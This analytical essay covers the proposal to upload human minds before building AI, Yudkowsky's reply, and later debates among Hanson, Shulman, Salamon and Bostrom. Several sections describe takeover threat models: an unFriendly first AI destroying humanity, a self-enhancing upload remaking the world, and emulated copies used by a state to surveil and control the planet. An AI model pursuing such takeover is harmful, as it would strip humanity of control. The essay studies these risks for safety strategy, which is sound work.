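# Whole-Brain Emulation Before AI: The Uploads-First Objection to Friendly AI and Yudkowsky's Reply

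## The proposal to upload human minds before building AI

The uploads-first objection holds that people should develop uploading before they build artificial intelligence that can outthink them. Uploading means copying the working structure of a particular human brain into a computer so that the person's mind runs there as software. Many people who worry about advanced AI think that a machine far cleverer than its makers, with the wrong goals, could kill everyone. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), gave an early illustration in which someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. According to the objection, if it is so hard to give good goals to a mind built from nothing, people should copy some human minds first. These uploads would have human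 values, could run faster than biological people and improve themselves with care, and could then face the problem of superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

The uploads-first objection is to the Friendly AI research programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for a benevolent AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and Friendly AI came to mean AI built so that its goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous may still doubt that this is the right work to focus on. Yudkowsky (2006) gave that doubt to an imagined speaker in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume published in 2008. The speaker begins, "The prospect of AI makes me nervous."

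Whole-brain emulation (WBE) is software that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by modelling its parts and their connections. An upload, which the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", is a person's mind running as such an emulation. De novo AI is AI that people design or train from scratch without copying any particular brain. Neuromorphic AI falls between the two, since it borrows principles or parts from the brain but copies no individual. Research aimed at uploads could produce neuromorphic AI along the way, and this use of emulation knowledge is called spillover.

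### What an emulation takes

After a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a detailed technical survey of the subject. They took the word "emulation" from computer science. A simulation only has to match a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the system's internal causes and effects, down to some chosen level of detail. For example, a program that emulates an old games console reproduces the bits in the console's memory and the rules by which its processor changes them, but not the currents in its wires.

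Whole-brain emulation requires a level, somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, below which finer detail no longer matters to what happens above. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it. Whether brains have it is an open empirical question. If they do, an emulation needs three inputs: a scan, models of how the scanned parts process signals, and enough computing power to run the models together.

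The scan has to cover the entire brain at a resolution fine enough to show synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. The workshop's consensus was 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. In 2008 only electron microscopy seemed able to trace connections at that scale, and it works on slices of dead tissue. Magnetic resonance imaging can scan a living brain, but the diffusion of water molecules in the tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres. Making the first uploads would therefore probably destroy the original brains.

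Even a perfect wiring map would not be enough to run an emulation. Each neuron and synapse also needs a mathematical model of how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and software has to work out each model's settings, such as cell type and synapse strength, from the images. Sandberg and Bostrom call this step translation. For example, biologists had published the full wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons by 1986, but more than twenty years later neuroscientists still lacked detailed measurements of those neurons' electrical behaviour.

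Computing power is the easiest input to estimate, though the estimates vary enormously with the level of detail. Most of the workshop's participants expected the right level to lie in the range below. The figures are Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for one human brain. The earlier year in each pair is based on supercomputer trends continuing, and the later one on the slower trend in ordinary computers.

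| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory, in terabytes | Earliest year with enough processing for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons and state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| The same, plus ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| The same, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 or 2087 |

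Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if the middle row is detailed enough, the hardware should make human emulations possible before the middle of the century. Money can buy bigger computers and more microscopes, but they thought it would do much less to close gaps in neuroscience.

There is also the philosophical trouble that most people think of first. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, splits it into two questions: whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. David Chalmers leans towards yes on consciousness and is unsure about identity, enough to hesitate before any procedure that destroyed the brain. Both questions matter a great deal to a volunteer. They matter less to the safety argument, which needs an upload to reason and choose as its original would have, whoever it is and whatever it feels. (They come back if uploads are to *replace*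 humanity, since a future full of unconscious uploads might be worth very little.)

### From Moravec's surgeon to Hanson's port

The idea of uploading predates its use as a safety proposal. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularized a technical version of it in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the book's best-known scene, retold in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), a patient lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of brain and writes a program that models them. The patient presses a button to substitute the program for the living tissue, and repeats the test until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the tissue and moves down a layer, continuing until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, where it can speed up, copy itself and travel as a signal.

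In this story intelligent machines exist before people are uploaded, which is the reverse of the order the uploads-first camp wants, and one of the machines performs the surgery. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book for *The New Yorker*, quotes Moravec's expectation that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once robots outcompete it. Moravec offered mind transfer as a way for people to keep up with their machines, and was disappointed by the thought of spending a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk.

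Moravec also estimated how much computing the brain's work requires. He took the number of instructions per second an efficient vision program needs to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain. This gave 10 trillion (10¹³) instructions per second, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the figure in the first row of the table. The units differ a little, but most of the gap arises because Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the brain's work, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to imitate its parts. If both estimates are anywhere near right, a computer much too weak to emulate a brain could still be powerful enough to match one, provided somebody knew what program to write.

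Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) begins with that proviso. He supposes that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people ever take on. Hardware keeps getting cheaper, so computers reach the power of a human brain well before anyone can write human-level software for them. He also supposes that neuroscientists meanwhile learn how small brain units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, behave, but not how the whole is organised. They could then take a brain apart, record each unit with its state and connections, and run the complete model. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, presented the difficulty of AI as a personal impression and added that many AI researchers disagreed.

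The argument rests on a comparison with porting software. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can rewrite it, which requires knowing what the program does and how. The programmer can instead port it, translating it piece by piece into the new machine's terms, which requires knowing the language it is written in but not why it works. Building AI from scratch is like rewriting the program, while uploading is like porting it, with the behaviour of the brain's small units as the language. Hanson's engineers therefore don't need the comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture that Moravec's surgeon needed.

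Sandberg and Bostrom accept the main point, that one could know all the brain's components and their interactions without seeing how these produce intelligence. But they add that people building an emulation would still need some theory of brain function to recognise which data matter, and some grasp of higher-level phenomena to test whether the result works. This qualification matters because builders of neuromorphic AI would also want this sort of understanding.

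Most of Hanson's essay is about economics. Uploads can copy themselves, and each copy is already trained. Suppose an upload who practises contract law is willing to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She, or a few like her, would keep making copies until lawyers' wages fell to the lowest that any such upload would accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of one person. The same would happen in many other trades. Total wealth would rise while wages collapsed, and selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson expected human values to evolve quickly under this pressure.

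Hanson wanted uploading to come sooner, but for reasons unrelated to AI risk. He argued that computers would keep improving during any delay, so a late transition would be more sudden, with more danger of military and social instability, and would give the first few people uploaded a larger lead over everyone else. Near the end of his forecast, he listed human-level AI among the developments that could end the upload era, and he found it particularly hard to see past that point. The uploads-first objection depends on a prediction about how the second transition, the arrival of superhuman AI in a world that already has uploads, would go. Hanson made no such prediction in 1994.

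### Changing the order on purpose

Turning the forecast into a plan requires believing that people can choose which technology comes first. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He doubted that bans would be enough, because bans on profitable technologies get violated, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. He proposed a policy he called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. For instance, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens.

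Bostrom applied this to superintelligence and concluded that it should come early, before advanced nanotechnology, because humanity will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and having it early would help with other risks. He allowed one main exception: nanotechnology might usefully come first if it matters that superintelligence comes through uploading instead of AI, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. He therefore raised the uploads-first idea only conditionally, and did not say whether the route does matter.

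People who raise the objection are usually asserting three things at once:

1. A world that gets uploads before superhuman AI is safer than one that gets de novo AI first.
2. Deliberate effort can bring that order about.
3. Effort should therefore go into uploading instead of Friendly AI.

Claim 1 requires more than an accurate copy. Something would also have to restrain copying and self-enhancement for as long as it takes to deal with AI. The claim sounds obvious because a faithful upload keeps its original's values, which no one can promise for a de novo AI, and Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman later made a case for it. But the two works above both give reasons for doubt. Bostrom lists "take-over by a transcending upload" among his existential risks. In that scenario, one upload enhances itself, uses the gains to enhance itself further, leaves everybody else behind and remakes the world to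 suit its own preferences. Hanson's scenario suggests that values could change even without a takeover. If competition among copies reshapes values fast enough, the minds that eventually meet superhuman AI may care about rather different things from the people who were first scanned.

Even if claim 1 is true, claim 2 can still be false, as Hanson's condition shows. If AI is very hard, uploads come first without any help. If AI is fairly easy, it arrives while researchers are still scanning mouse brains, and no plausible budget would let uploads come first. A push for emulation changes the order only when the two technologies would otherwise arrive at about the same time, which is also when spillover into AI does the most damage. Sandberg and Bostrom list neuromorphic engineering from partial results, with AI among its uses, as one of the benefits of emulation research.

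Claim 3 can fail even when the first two hold, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Let *p* be the chance that uploads come first, *a* the chance that things go well if they do, and *b* the chance that things go well if de novo AI comes first. The overall chance of a good outcome is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Claim 1 is that *a* is greater than *b*. Claim 2 is that work on uploading can raise *p* by a useful amount Δ*p*, which increases the chance of a good outcome by Δ*p*(*a* − *b*). Friendly AI work instead raises *b* by Δ*b*, which increases that chance by (1 − *p*)Δ*b*. In an invented example, *p* is 10%, *a* is 60% and *b* is 30%. An upload programme that raised *p* by 5 percentage points, which would be extremely hard, would add 1.5 points to the chance of a good outcome. The same effort spent on Friendly AI would add 1.8 points if it raised *b* by only 2 points. In this example, claims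 1 and 2 are true but claim 3 is false.

The sum slightly favors uploading. It leaves out spillover, and it counts no benefit from Friendly AI work in worlds where uploads come first, even though the uploads there would still face the second transition and could use the research. But if Friendly AI work is so hard that the same effort raises *b* by only 1 point, its gain drops to 0.9 and uploading comes out well ahead.

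## Yudkowsky's reply, 2006 to 2008

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, argued that AI would very probably arrive before anyone could upload and upgrade a human being, and that putting off Friendly AI research in the hope of uploads could be fatal. This is the August 2006 draft of the chapter in which the nervous speaker appears, and it gives the argument its own section, "AI versus human intelligence enhancement". The published chapter, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), omits that section and has only a short paragraph on enhancing humans. Yudkowsky (2007) put the draft on his own website.

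The speaker wants to scan people into computers neuron by neuron and then upgrade them, "slowly but surely", until they are superintelligent, before anyone develops AI. Yudkowsky asks whether this could happen before he asks whether it would be good, because people get attached to attractive options that turn out to be unavailable. He and the speaker disagree about which kind of mind comes first, but they agree that people will someday have to deal with a mind that exceeds the present human limit, unless no mind ever does. If people get through the first encounter, they can ask smarter minds for help with later ones.

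### Why AI would probably arrive first

A computer running a brain emulation needs far more useful computing power than the brain itself has, because it has to reproduce every quirk of the biology that affects how the brain processes information. An AI's designers avoid this overhead because they can choose whatever methods suit their hardware. The gap between Moravec's estimate and Sandberg and Bostrom's gives some idea of how large the overhead might be.

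The next step is to scan the brain, which Yudkowsky expected to require molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things with atomic precision. The same technology could probably produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined, so AI researchers would by then have more than enough computing power. The assumption that scanning requires nanotechnology has held up poorly. Yudkowsky noted a 1989 suggestion by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that unrevolutionary improvements in electron microscopy might be enough, and participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop also looked to electron microscopes. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a later online discussion, one participant cites an estimate that X-rays from a particle accelerator could scan a human brain in about a year. But the point about computing power doesn't depend on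 nanotechnology, because anyone who can run an emulation has a computer more powerful than a brain.

The scanning technology would also develop gradually. For some years before the first upload, neuroscientists would have extremely detailed pictures of neural circuits at work and would presumably be trying to understand them. Some of what they learned would help people building AI, a kind of spillover that Bostrom later examined at length.

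Upgrading the upload is harder still, because making an uploaded mind more intelligent requires very detailed knowledge of the brain's high-level functions and how they contribute to intelligence. The brain also did not evolve to be easy to alter. Its parts work within narrow limits, and even a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can trigger schizophrenia. An upgrade might therefore make an upload more intelligent but also drive it insane.

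Yudkowsky concluded that the ability to upload implies "overwhelmingly more computing power, and probably far better cognitive science" than it takes to build an AI. He then listed what people could do with only part of the technology and knowledge that the speaker's plan requires:

- improve biological brains where they are, for instance by working new neurons into them;
- link brains usefully to computers;
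- link brains usefully to one another;
- build AI.

Three of these four are ways of enhancing humans, so the list is a reason to think that upgraded uploads won't come first, but not that AI will. Yudkowsky doubted the biological routes for separate reasons. He feared that the poor designs produced by natural selection would slow the work, that regulators would refuse to approve experiments on people, and that enhanced humans would need years to learn their trade, as geniuses do now.

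Yudkowsky also argued that raising an average person's IQ to 140 would give humanity no new abilities, since people with an IQ of 140 already exist. He thought that to matter for existential risk, a technique had to produce a nice, sane mind that was smarter than any human. Otherwise, it might be better to find an extremely smart living person and set them to work on the problem.

### The bird and the 747

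Yudkowsky compares building a Boeing 747 from scratch, which is not easy, with scaling up a bird until it is as big as a 747 and flies as fast. The bird's design would have to be altered step by step, with every intermediate design still viable, and then a living bird would have to be put through the same changes without being killed or injured. He doesn't rule this out, but says it would be easier to build the 747 and then, metaphorically, have the 747 upgrade the bird.

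Yudkowsky uses the comparison to argue that nobody can scale up a brain without understanding how intelligence works. The idea of starting with a brain appeals because brains already have intelligence and nobody knows how to make it. Someone ignorant of aerodynamics might want to start with a bird for the same reason, since it seems to have a mysterious essence of flight that a heap of aluminium lacks. But nobody can redesign a bird to fly at the size of an airliner without working out how flight works, and anyone who has worked that out can apply it to the aluminium. Yudkowsky writes that you cannot sculpt the essence "until flight has ceased to be a mysterious essence unto you".

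This fits upgrading well but plain uploading rather badly, because the appeal of Hanson's comparison with porting software was that people can copy a thing without understanding it. In an exchange with Hanson about how long emulation would take, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone in the history of technology had first reproduced a useful natural effect by imitating biology at a lower level, without understanding what produced the effect. One example would not surprise him, but three would, and so would a single major one. Cars do not imitate the biochemistry of horses, and sonar does not imitate that of bats. In 1880, a machine that flew unlike a bird was a better bet than one that copied a bird's muscles and wingbeats, even though it was much harder to imagine. He added that his argument was about whether AI or emulation would come first, and was no reason to expect AI soon.

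The pattern is real, but it may not apply to brains. Nobody in 1880 had a machine that could simulate a horse, whereas a general-purpose computer can simulate anything whose parts follow known rules, given enough time and memory. If neurons work by such rules, uploading could be the major example Yudkowsky was missing. But if the builders need a theory of the brain to tell which details matter, as Sandberg and Bostrom partly conceded, uploading looks more like the mechanical bird.

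The 747 is also an odd analogy for AI, because engineers understand a 747. Elsewhere in the same draft, Yudkowsky worries that researchers will pile up algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding the combined system, and will believe without good grounds that the result is friendly. Such an AI needs less theory than an upgraded upload, which makes it even more likely to arrive first, but it would be nothing like an airliner that has passed its safety checks.

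### What waiting could cost

Yudkowsky's case against waiting rests on what he called a first-mover effect. Suppose the first AI to pass some threshold, such as runaway self-improvement, could wipe out humanity if it were unFriendly, and could prevent any later AI from doing so if it were Friendly. Then almost everything depends on that one AI, and a careful project has to succeed at its first attempt, ahead of any less careful rival. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were most likely. He also argued that preparing for them was safer, because the work would still be useful if AI improved slowly, whereas plans that assumed slow improvement would fail catastrophically if a jump occurred.

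Yudkowsky judged the strategy of waiting for enhanced humans in the same way. If AI is naturally far harder than human enhancement, the enhanced humans arrive in time, and skipping Friendly AI work does no harm. If AI is easier, it arrives when nobody knows how to make it Friendly, and "the wait could be fatal". He concluded that deliberately not working on Friendly AI could help in only a relatively small range of possibilities, and would be irrelevant or harmful in a large one.

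He doesn't spell out what the small range contains, but it isn't hard to guess. Abstaining helps if Friendly AI research would itself have hastened AI, or if the people who abstain go and speed up uploading instead, and in either case the race has to be close enough for this to change the winner. The symbols used earlier make the trade-off explicit: *p* is the chance that uploads come first, *a* the chance of a good outcome if they do, and *b* the chance of a good outcome if AI comes first. Let abstaining raise *p* by *δ* and lower *b* by *ε*. The overall chance of a good outcome then changes by

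*δ*(*a* − *b*) − (1 − *p* − *δ*)*ε*.

With the same invented figures as before (*p* at 10%, *a* at 60% and *b* at 30%), if abstaining lowers *b* by 2 points, it must raise *p* by about 5.6 points to break even. If *p* starts at 50% instead, it must rise by about 3 points. Either increase is a lot to expect from a few researchers abstaining.

But if early Friendly AI research achieves nothing, *ε* is zero and waiting loses nothing. Yudkowsky thought the research had to start early because it would take so long. He cited a rule of thumb that outstanding work in any field takes at least ten years of effort, and he denied that Friendly AI was a module that someone could invent when needed and add to a finished design. This is a reason to start early if the problem can be solved, but it isn't evidence that the early work will succeed.

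The argument is also not an objection to a person working on uploading while others work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pleasantly surprised" if augmented humans built a Friendly AI before anyone else got the chance. He thought people who wanted that outcome would probably have to work hard to speed up enhancement, since it would be difficult to convince him to slow down.

The chapter's next section, which did appear in print in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, is about how much people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Yudkowsky argued that a small group with enough talent and money can speed up a technology. Slowing one down takes a majority, such as a majority of a legislature, and stopping one tends to take everybody, which he considered unworkable. He therefore suggested asking which technologies people would prefer to have first, but only considering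 orders they could bring about. He granted that success in enhancing humans would make Friendly AI easier. But if one of the two is naturally much easier than the other, no one may be able to reverse their order.

Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because it would help people deal with nanotechnology. He argued that nanotechnology would not help anyone make an AI Friendly, and that its huge computers would make AI of any kind easier to build. Bostrom had allowed that it might be useful to develop nanotechnology first if uploading was the better route to superintelligence. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the added danger would outweigh that benefit, because the nanotechnology that helps people scan brains would also give everyone working on AI cheap computing.

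The same worry lies behind his joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The name plays on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Yudkowsky's point was that computing power can substitute for theory. As hardware improves, people need to understand less to build an AI, but making it Friendly gets no easier. He counted any technology that increases computing power as a net negative, and uploading needs a great deal of computing power.

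Yudkowsky was more divided on whether enhanced humans would be desirable. He thought a nice human already has all the moral complexity that the makers of a Friendly AI would have to supply, but that people can design an AI for stable self-improvement, with safety margins that the brain did not evolve. He also saw a danger of insanity that grows as a mind moves further from the brain's natural design, and a risk that an evil augmented human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

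Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter. He had considered working on human enhancement at the start of his career, but chose AI mainly because he did not expect enhancement to arrive in time to make much difference. He was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing people. He allowed that some other technique might be easier and safer than AI and also powerful enough to matter, in which case, he wrote, "I may switch jobs."

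### Fast copies without upgrades

Yudkowsky described the speaker's plan as a deliberately extreme case, and a good part of his reply works only because the plan is extreme. If engineers instead made ten thousand unaltered copies of one able researcher and ran each at a hundred times normal speed, they would get a million years of research every year without anyone having to learn how the brain produces intelligence. The objections about understanding the brain well enough to improve it, and about driving it mad in the process, would no longer apply. Neither would the worry about long training, since every copy would already be trained. *We have to Upgrade*, a later discussion of how humans might keep up with AI, treats speed and copying as the minimum an emulation offers and gradual enhancement as a further possibility.

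These copies don't strictly meet Yudkowsky's standard, because none of them is smarter than human. He quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living", run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. But Yudkowsky set that standard because finding one extremely smart person might be more productive, and uploading would let people make ten thousand copies of that person. The copies would also be working on Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky believed ordinary, fallible humans could succeed in building. If they can, a million years of their work would be worth having, so the uploads-first camp has the stronger argument on this point.

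Timing is a separate question, because even the plainest upload needs the computer and the scan. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think that anyone who can run an upload has enough hardware for AI. His argument is weakest in moving from having that hardware to knowing how to build AI. Hanson's 1994 forecast described a world with plenty of hardware and no idea what program to write for it. The dispute is over how much cognitive science AI requires, and on that point Yudkowsky says only "probably".

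The history of flight gives some support to the idea that know-how soon follows once enough power is available. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a character called Shorty forecasts flying machines from the power-to-weight ratio of engines. A sceptic replies that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so it hardly matters when engines match bird muscle. The data on early engines support Shorty's forecast. But flight is only one case, and fusion power is a counterexample. Physicists knew roughly what temperatures and pressures a fusion reactor needed, but for decades no one could build a fusion power station.

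Judging by the roundworm, detailed pictures of neural circuits may also help less than Yudkowsky supposed. But a human upload needs working models as well as pictures. By the time neuroscientists have those models, they will probably have tested them on mice, where they could pause an emulation, change one thing and see what happened. Someone would very likely learn something useful for AI from that.

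Researchers still disagree about how much they would have to learn about intelligence to make the first upload. The essay *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes a program that perfectly simulates a particular adult who is very smart and nice, but that nobody can interpret and that mostly breaks if anyone changes it. The essay presents such uploads as desirable but says they probably can't be made without reverse-engineering the brain. If that is right, people will understand a good deal about intelligence before the first upload runs, and Yudkowsky's order probably holds even for uploads that nobody ever upgrades. If neuroscientists can copy a brain part by part without learning how it works, the order depends mainly on how hard AI is to invent, and Yudkowsky offered little evidence about that except the history of other inventions.

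## Hanson, Salamon, Shulman and Bostrom on the order of arrival, 2008 to 2017

Uploads can help with AI only if their own arrival stays under control. Hanson and Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, disagreed about this in November 2008, during a longer blog debate about "foom", the debaters' word for an AI improving itself so fast that it or its owners could take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

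### Would uploads arrive suddenly?

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" describes a world with emulations but no other machine intelligence. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less to run than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so he expected dozens of groups to try to build one once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first working emulation would be expensive, and its makers would look for shortcuts to reduce the cost, checking that the emulated person stayed sane. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily and further savings to come slowly. He thought leaks would limit the leading group's head start to about a year. That group might make trillions, and its country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but he could not see a takeover unless a powerful cartel or a strong world government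 backed it.

Shulman replied that emulations would do the research on emulations. Once a project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than an engineer's wage, it no longer has to find and train experts, and is limited only by its supply of computers. A project that reached this point with a few thousand people of mixed ability could then run millions of copies of the best of them.

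Shulman put this into symbols. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulations. Let *h* be the amount of hardware the project has, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*),

because the project has *h* times *e* researchers at work, and *e* rises as they learn more. Knowledge doubles at a steady rate only if *e* rises in proportion to *s*. If *e* rises faster than that, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if it rises more slowly, each takes longer. Extra hardware speeds up everything. Suppose that *e* is proportional to *s* and knowledge doubles once a year. If a government then gives the project ten times as much hardware, the doubling time falls to about five weeks.

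Nobody knows how *e* depends on *s*. If Hanson is right that the easy savings run out, *e* flattens and the burst of progress fades. But even he expected savings of several orders of magnitude first, and a project that cut the computing power needed for each emulated researcher by a factor of a thousand could run a thousand times as many on the same machines.

Yudkowsky doubted that such savings were possible without a deep theory of the brain. He argued that anyone who could make upload software a thousand times more efficient, without driving the uploads insane, could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that his baseline was a first emulation, which would probably copy far more detail than necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates give his reply some support. By those estimates, a model that tracks only firing neurons and synapses needs one ten-thousandth as much computing power as one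 that also tracks ion channels. Engineers could test whether the simpler model still behaves like the person.

Hanson's main objection was economic. If the leader could rent out its emulations, using them for research would cost it the rent it gave up, which is what a rival would pay to hire them. Owning them therefore gives the leader no special advantage in research. This is right once there is a market in emulated labour, but before the leader sells anything, a rival has no emulations to hire. Shulman pointed out that the leader has good reason to wait, since it could lose sole control of the design by selling. Hanson expected the revenue to be too tempting, with competitors only months behind. If Shulman was right about the speed of research, a few months' lead might be enough.

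Shulman also doubted that any government that understood the technology would leave it in private hands. He described a state project that scans only able and loyal people and regularly restores the copies to saved versions so that their values don't drift. The project uses the copies to run military robots, watch the population and do research, until it controls the whole planet. Hanson told him that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and said that emulation was no more winner-take-all than other technologies that undercut competitors on cost. Shulman answered that he did not think peace was impossible. He said that states in such a race would need treaties backed by inspection or have to trust the leader, and he preferred treaties.

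Both forecasts pose problems for the uploads-first camp. If nobody controls the upload world, as Hanson forecast, nobody in it can stop a rival from building AI. Under Shulman's forecast, one group might have enough control to hold AI back, but the outcome would then depend on which group it was.

Shulman also raised the possibility that uploads would work on AI itself. He invited Hanson to imagine studying for a hundred years in eight hours of real time, then splitting into a million copies running at a thousand times normal speed, and asked whether a month would not be enough to build a superhuman AI. A month at that rate comes to about 83 million years of work. The uploads-first plan is to use this labour for safety research, but whoever owns the uploads can just as easily use it to build AI.

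### Which technology should be ready last

Hanson did not think anyone would get to choose between uploads and AI. In a later online discussion, he wrote that people overestimate their influence on such large matters. At most, they might make an upload world come a bit sooner or make the transition a bit more stable. If he was right, the uploads-first plan fails even if getting uploads first would be safer.

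Hanson thought the transition would be more stable if computing power were the last of emulation's three inputs to be ready, after scanning and cell models. In 2009, IBM announced a simulation of a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat's brain has, which took 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of activity. The US military research agency DARPA was meanwhile spending at least $40 million on a processor that would mimic a mammal's brain. Hanson called this big news but not good news in *Bad Emulation Advance*.

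If computing power is the last technology to arrive, the first emulations are very expensive and take over jobs slowly as their costs fall. If scanning comes last, there may be enough computing power to run billions of copies of the first person scanned, and most economic niches may be full before anyone scans a hundredth person. Hanson thought cell modelling was the least predictable of the three technologies, because a sudden insight could start the transition without warning and give one team a large economic and military advantage. He concluded that DARPA was funding exactly the wrong research.

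Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley reached a similar conclusion in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They were less confident that it would help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, an order that would make the first population of emulations larger. Much also depended on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time, but if thieves can easily take it over, an emulation that steals computers can multiply at everyone else's expense.

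Yudkowsky also disliked faster hardware, but because it would make AI easier to build. Hanson, Eckersley and Sandberg, however, were mostly comparing one kind of upload transition with another. Their arguments favour early uploads over late ones, but do not settle whether trying to get uploads early would also bring AI early.

### What uploads could do with a lead

By 2010 Shulman thought it would probably be better for uploads to come before de novo AI, though he warned that further analysis might change this conclusion. He reported that people at the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute agreed. The first AI might be whichever design was easiest to build, with safety an afterthought. The makers of an emulation have less opportunity to sacrifice safety for ease, since an emulation that works at all probably has motives fairly close to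 those of the person they scanned.

He was much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of additional effort. Some preparations take decades, and he did not know whether the theory of safe AI or the institutions for managing uploads needed the earlier start. Scanning and neuroscience might also produce powerful AI well before they produced an upload. If people can see emulation coming long before it arrives, many others will prepare for it, so the few people who plan far ahead may do more good working on dangers with less warning.

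One reason for preferring uploads was that they might be unusually good at keeping agreements. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the group's aims. A superorganism can save a copy of a worker at a moment of peak alertness, run it for a short task, delete it and start again from the saved copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Restarting from the saved copy can also keep loyalties fixed, because each copy stops running before experience has time to change its values.

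People might not accept this. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But someone could hold the first view and still refuse to delete themselves every hour, and Hanson had asked during the 2008 exchange whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Shulman answered in the paper that competition would select for those who were willing. If wages fall to the bare cost of running an emulation, a group with even a modest advantage can outbid the others for computers, and a few willing people might be enough to start such a group.

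Superorganisms make it easier to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single power with effective control of the whole world. Shulman accepted that this raises the risk of a singleton with terrible values, including a permanent totalitarian state. It also lowers the risk that uploads compete until they have lost everything people now value. Two countries that distrust each other could enforce a ban on dangerous research with joint teams of inspectors copied from both sides. Regularly restoring the inspectors to saved versions would keep them from carrying one country's secrets back to the other. Shulman also suggested selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, since later ones might descend from them.

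Anna Salamon, who worked with Shulman at the Singularity Institute, presented their joint case in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every kind of thinking.) She argued that a world with uploads would be unstable. If human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can design it faster, so such a world would soon get AGI unless research somehow stopped for good. She thought that passing through this state would probably make a controlled outcome more likely than going straight to AI.

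Her main reason was that fast uploads could give the leading project more time. The United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If a project had the same lead in emulation and could run its uploads at a thousand times human speed, they would experience 4,000 years before the nearest rival caught up. In an ordinary race, the leader has to choose between stopping to work on safety and staying ahead, but this project could do the safety work and still be first.

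The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are optimistic. Hanson's limit of about a year would cut the figure to 1,000 years, which is still enormous. The speed is a bigger problem, because a thousandfold speedup requires a lot of spare computing power, in fast enough machines, when the first emulation works. Hanson, Eckersley and Sandberg wanted to avoid that situation because it makes the transition abrupt. If computers are ready last, the first uploads are slow and expensive, and a four-year lead is worth about four years. The uploads-first camp therefore probably can't have both a gradual transition and thousands of extra years at the start.

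Salamon gave another reason that depends less on the size of the lead. Under Yudkowsky's joking law of mad science, faster computers keep lowering the intelligence needed to destroy the world. But uploads run on computers, so they speed up as the machines do. When processors double in speed, an upload thinks twice as fast and gets no more calculations per hour of its own thought than before. From its point of view, progress in processors stops, and it has longer to keep track of the AI programs it is experimenting with. (This works for faster chips but not for more of them. An upload with ten times as many machines can still run a bigger AI.)

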